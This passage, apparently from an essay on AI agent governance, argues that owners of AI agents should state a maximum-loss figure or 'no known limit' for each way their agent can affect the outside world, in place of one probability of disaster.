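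So people commonly ask for narrower permissions, and there is a respectable reason not to demand a number as well. Goemans and colleagues put the threshold in their template into words because a number would suggest a precision that nobody can yet achieve. This is a good argument against inventing a probability of disaster, but it is weaker against a severity cap for an agent like the parcel company's, because calculating that cap requires no probability and only a few lines of arithmetic.

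A rule that required one maximum-loss figure for every agent would still do damage, because owners of agents that write to the public would have to make theirs up. A more workable rule would have owners list each way their agent can affect the outside world and, for each, give either a maximum loss or the words "no known limit". Owners of many agents in use today would probably have to write "no known limit" at least once.
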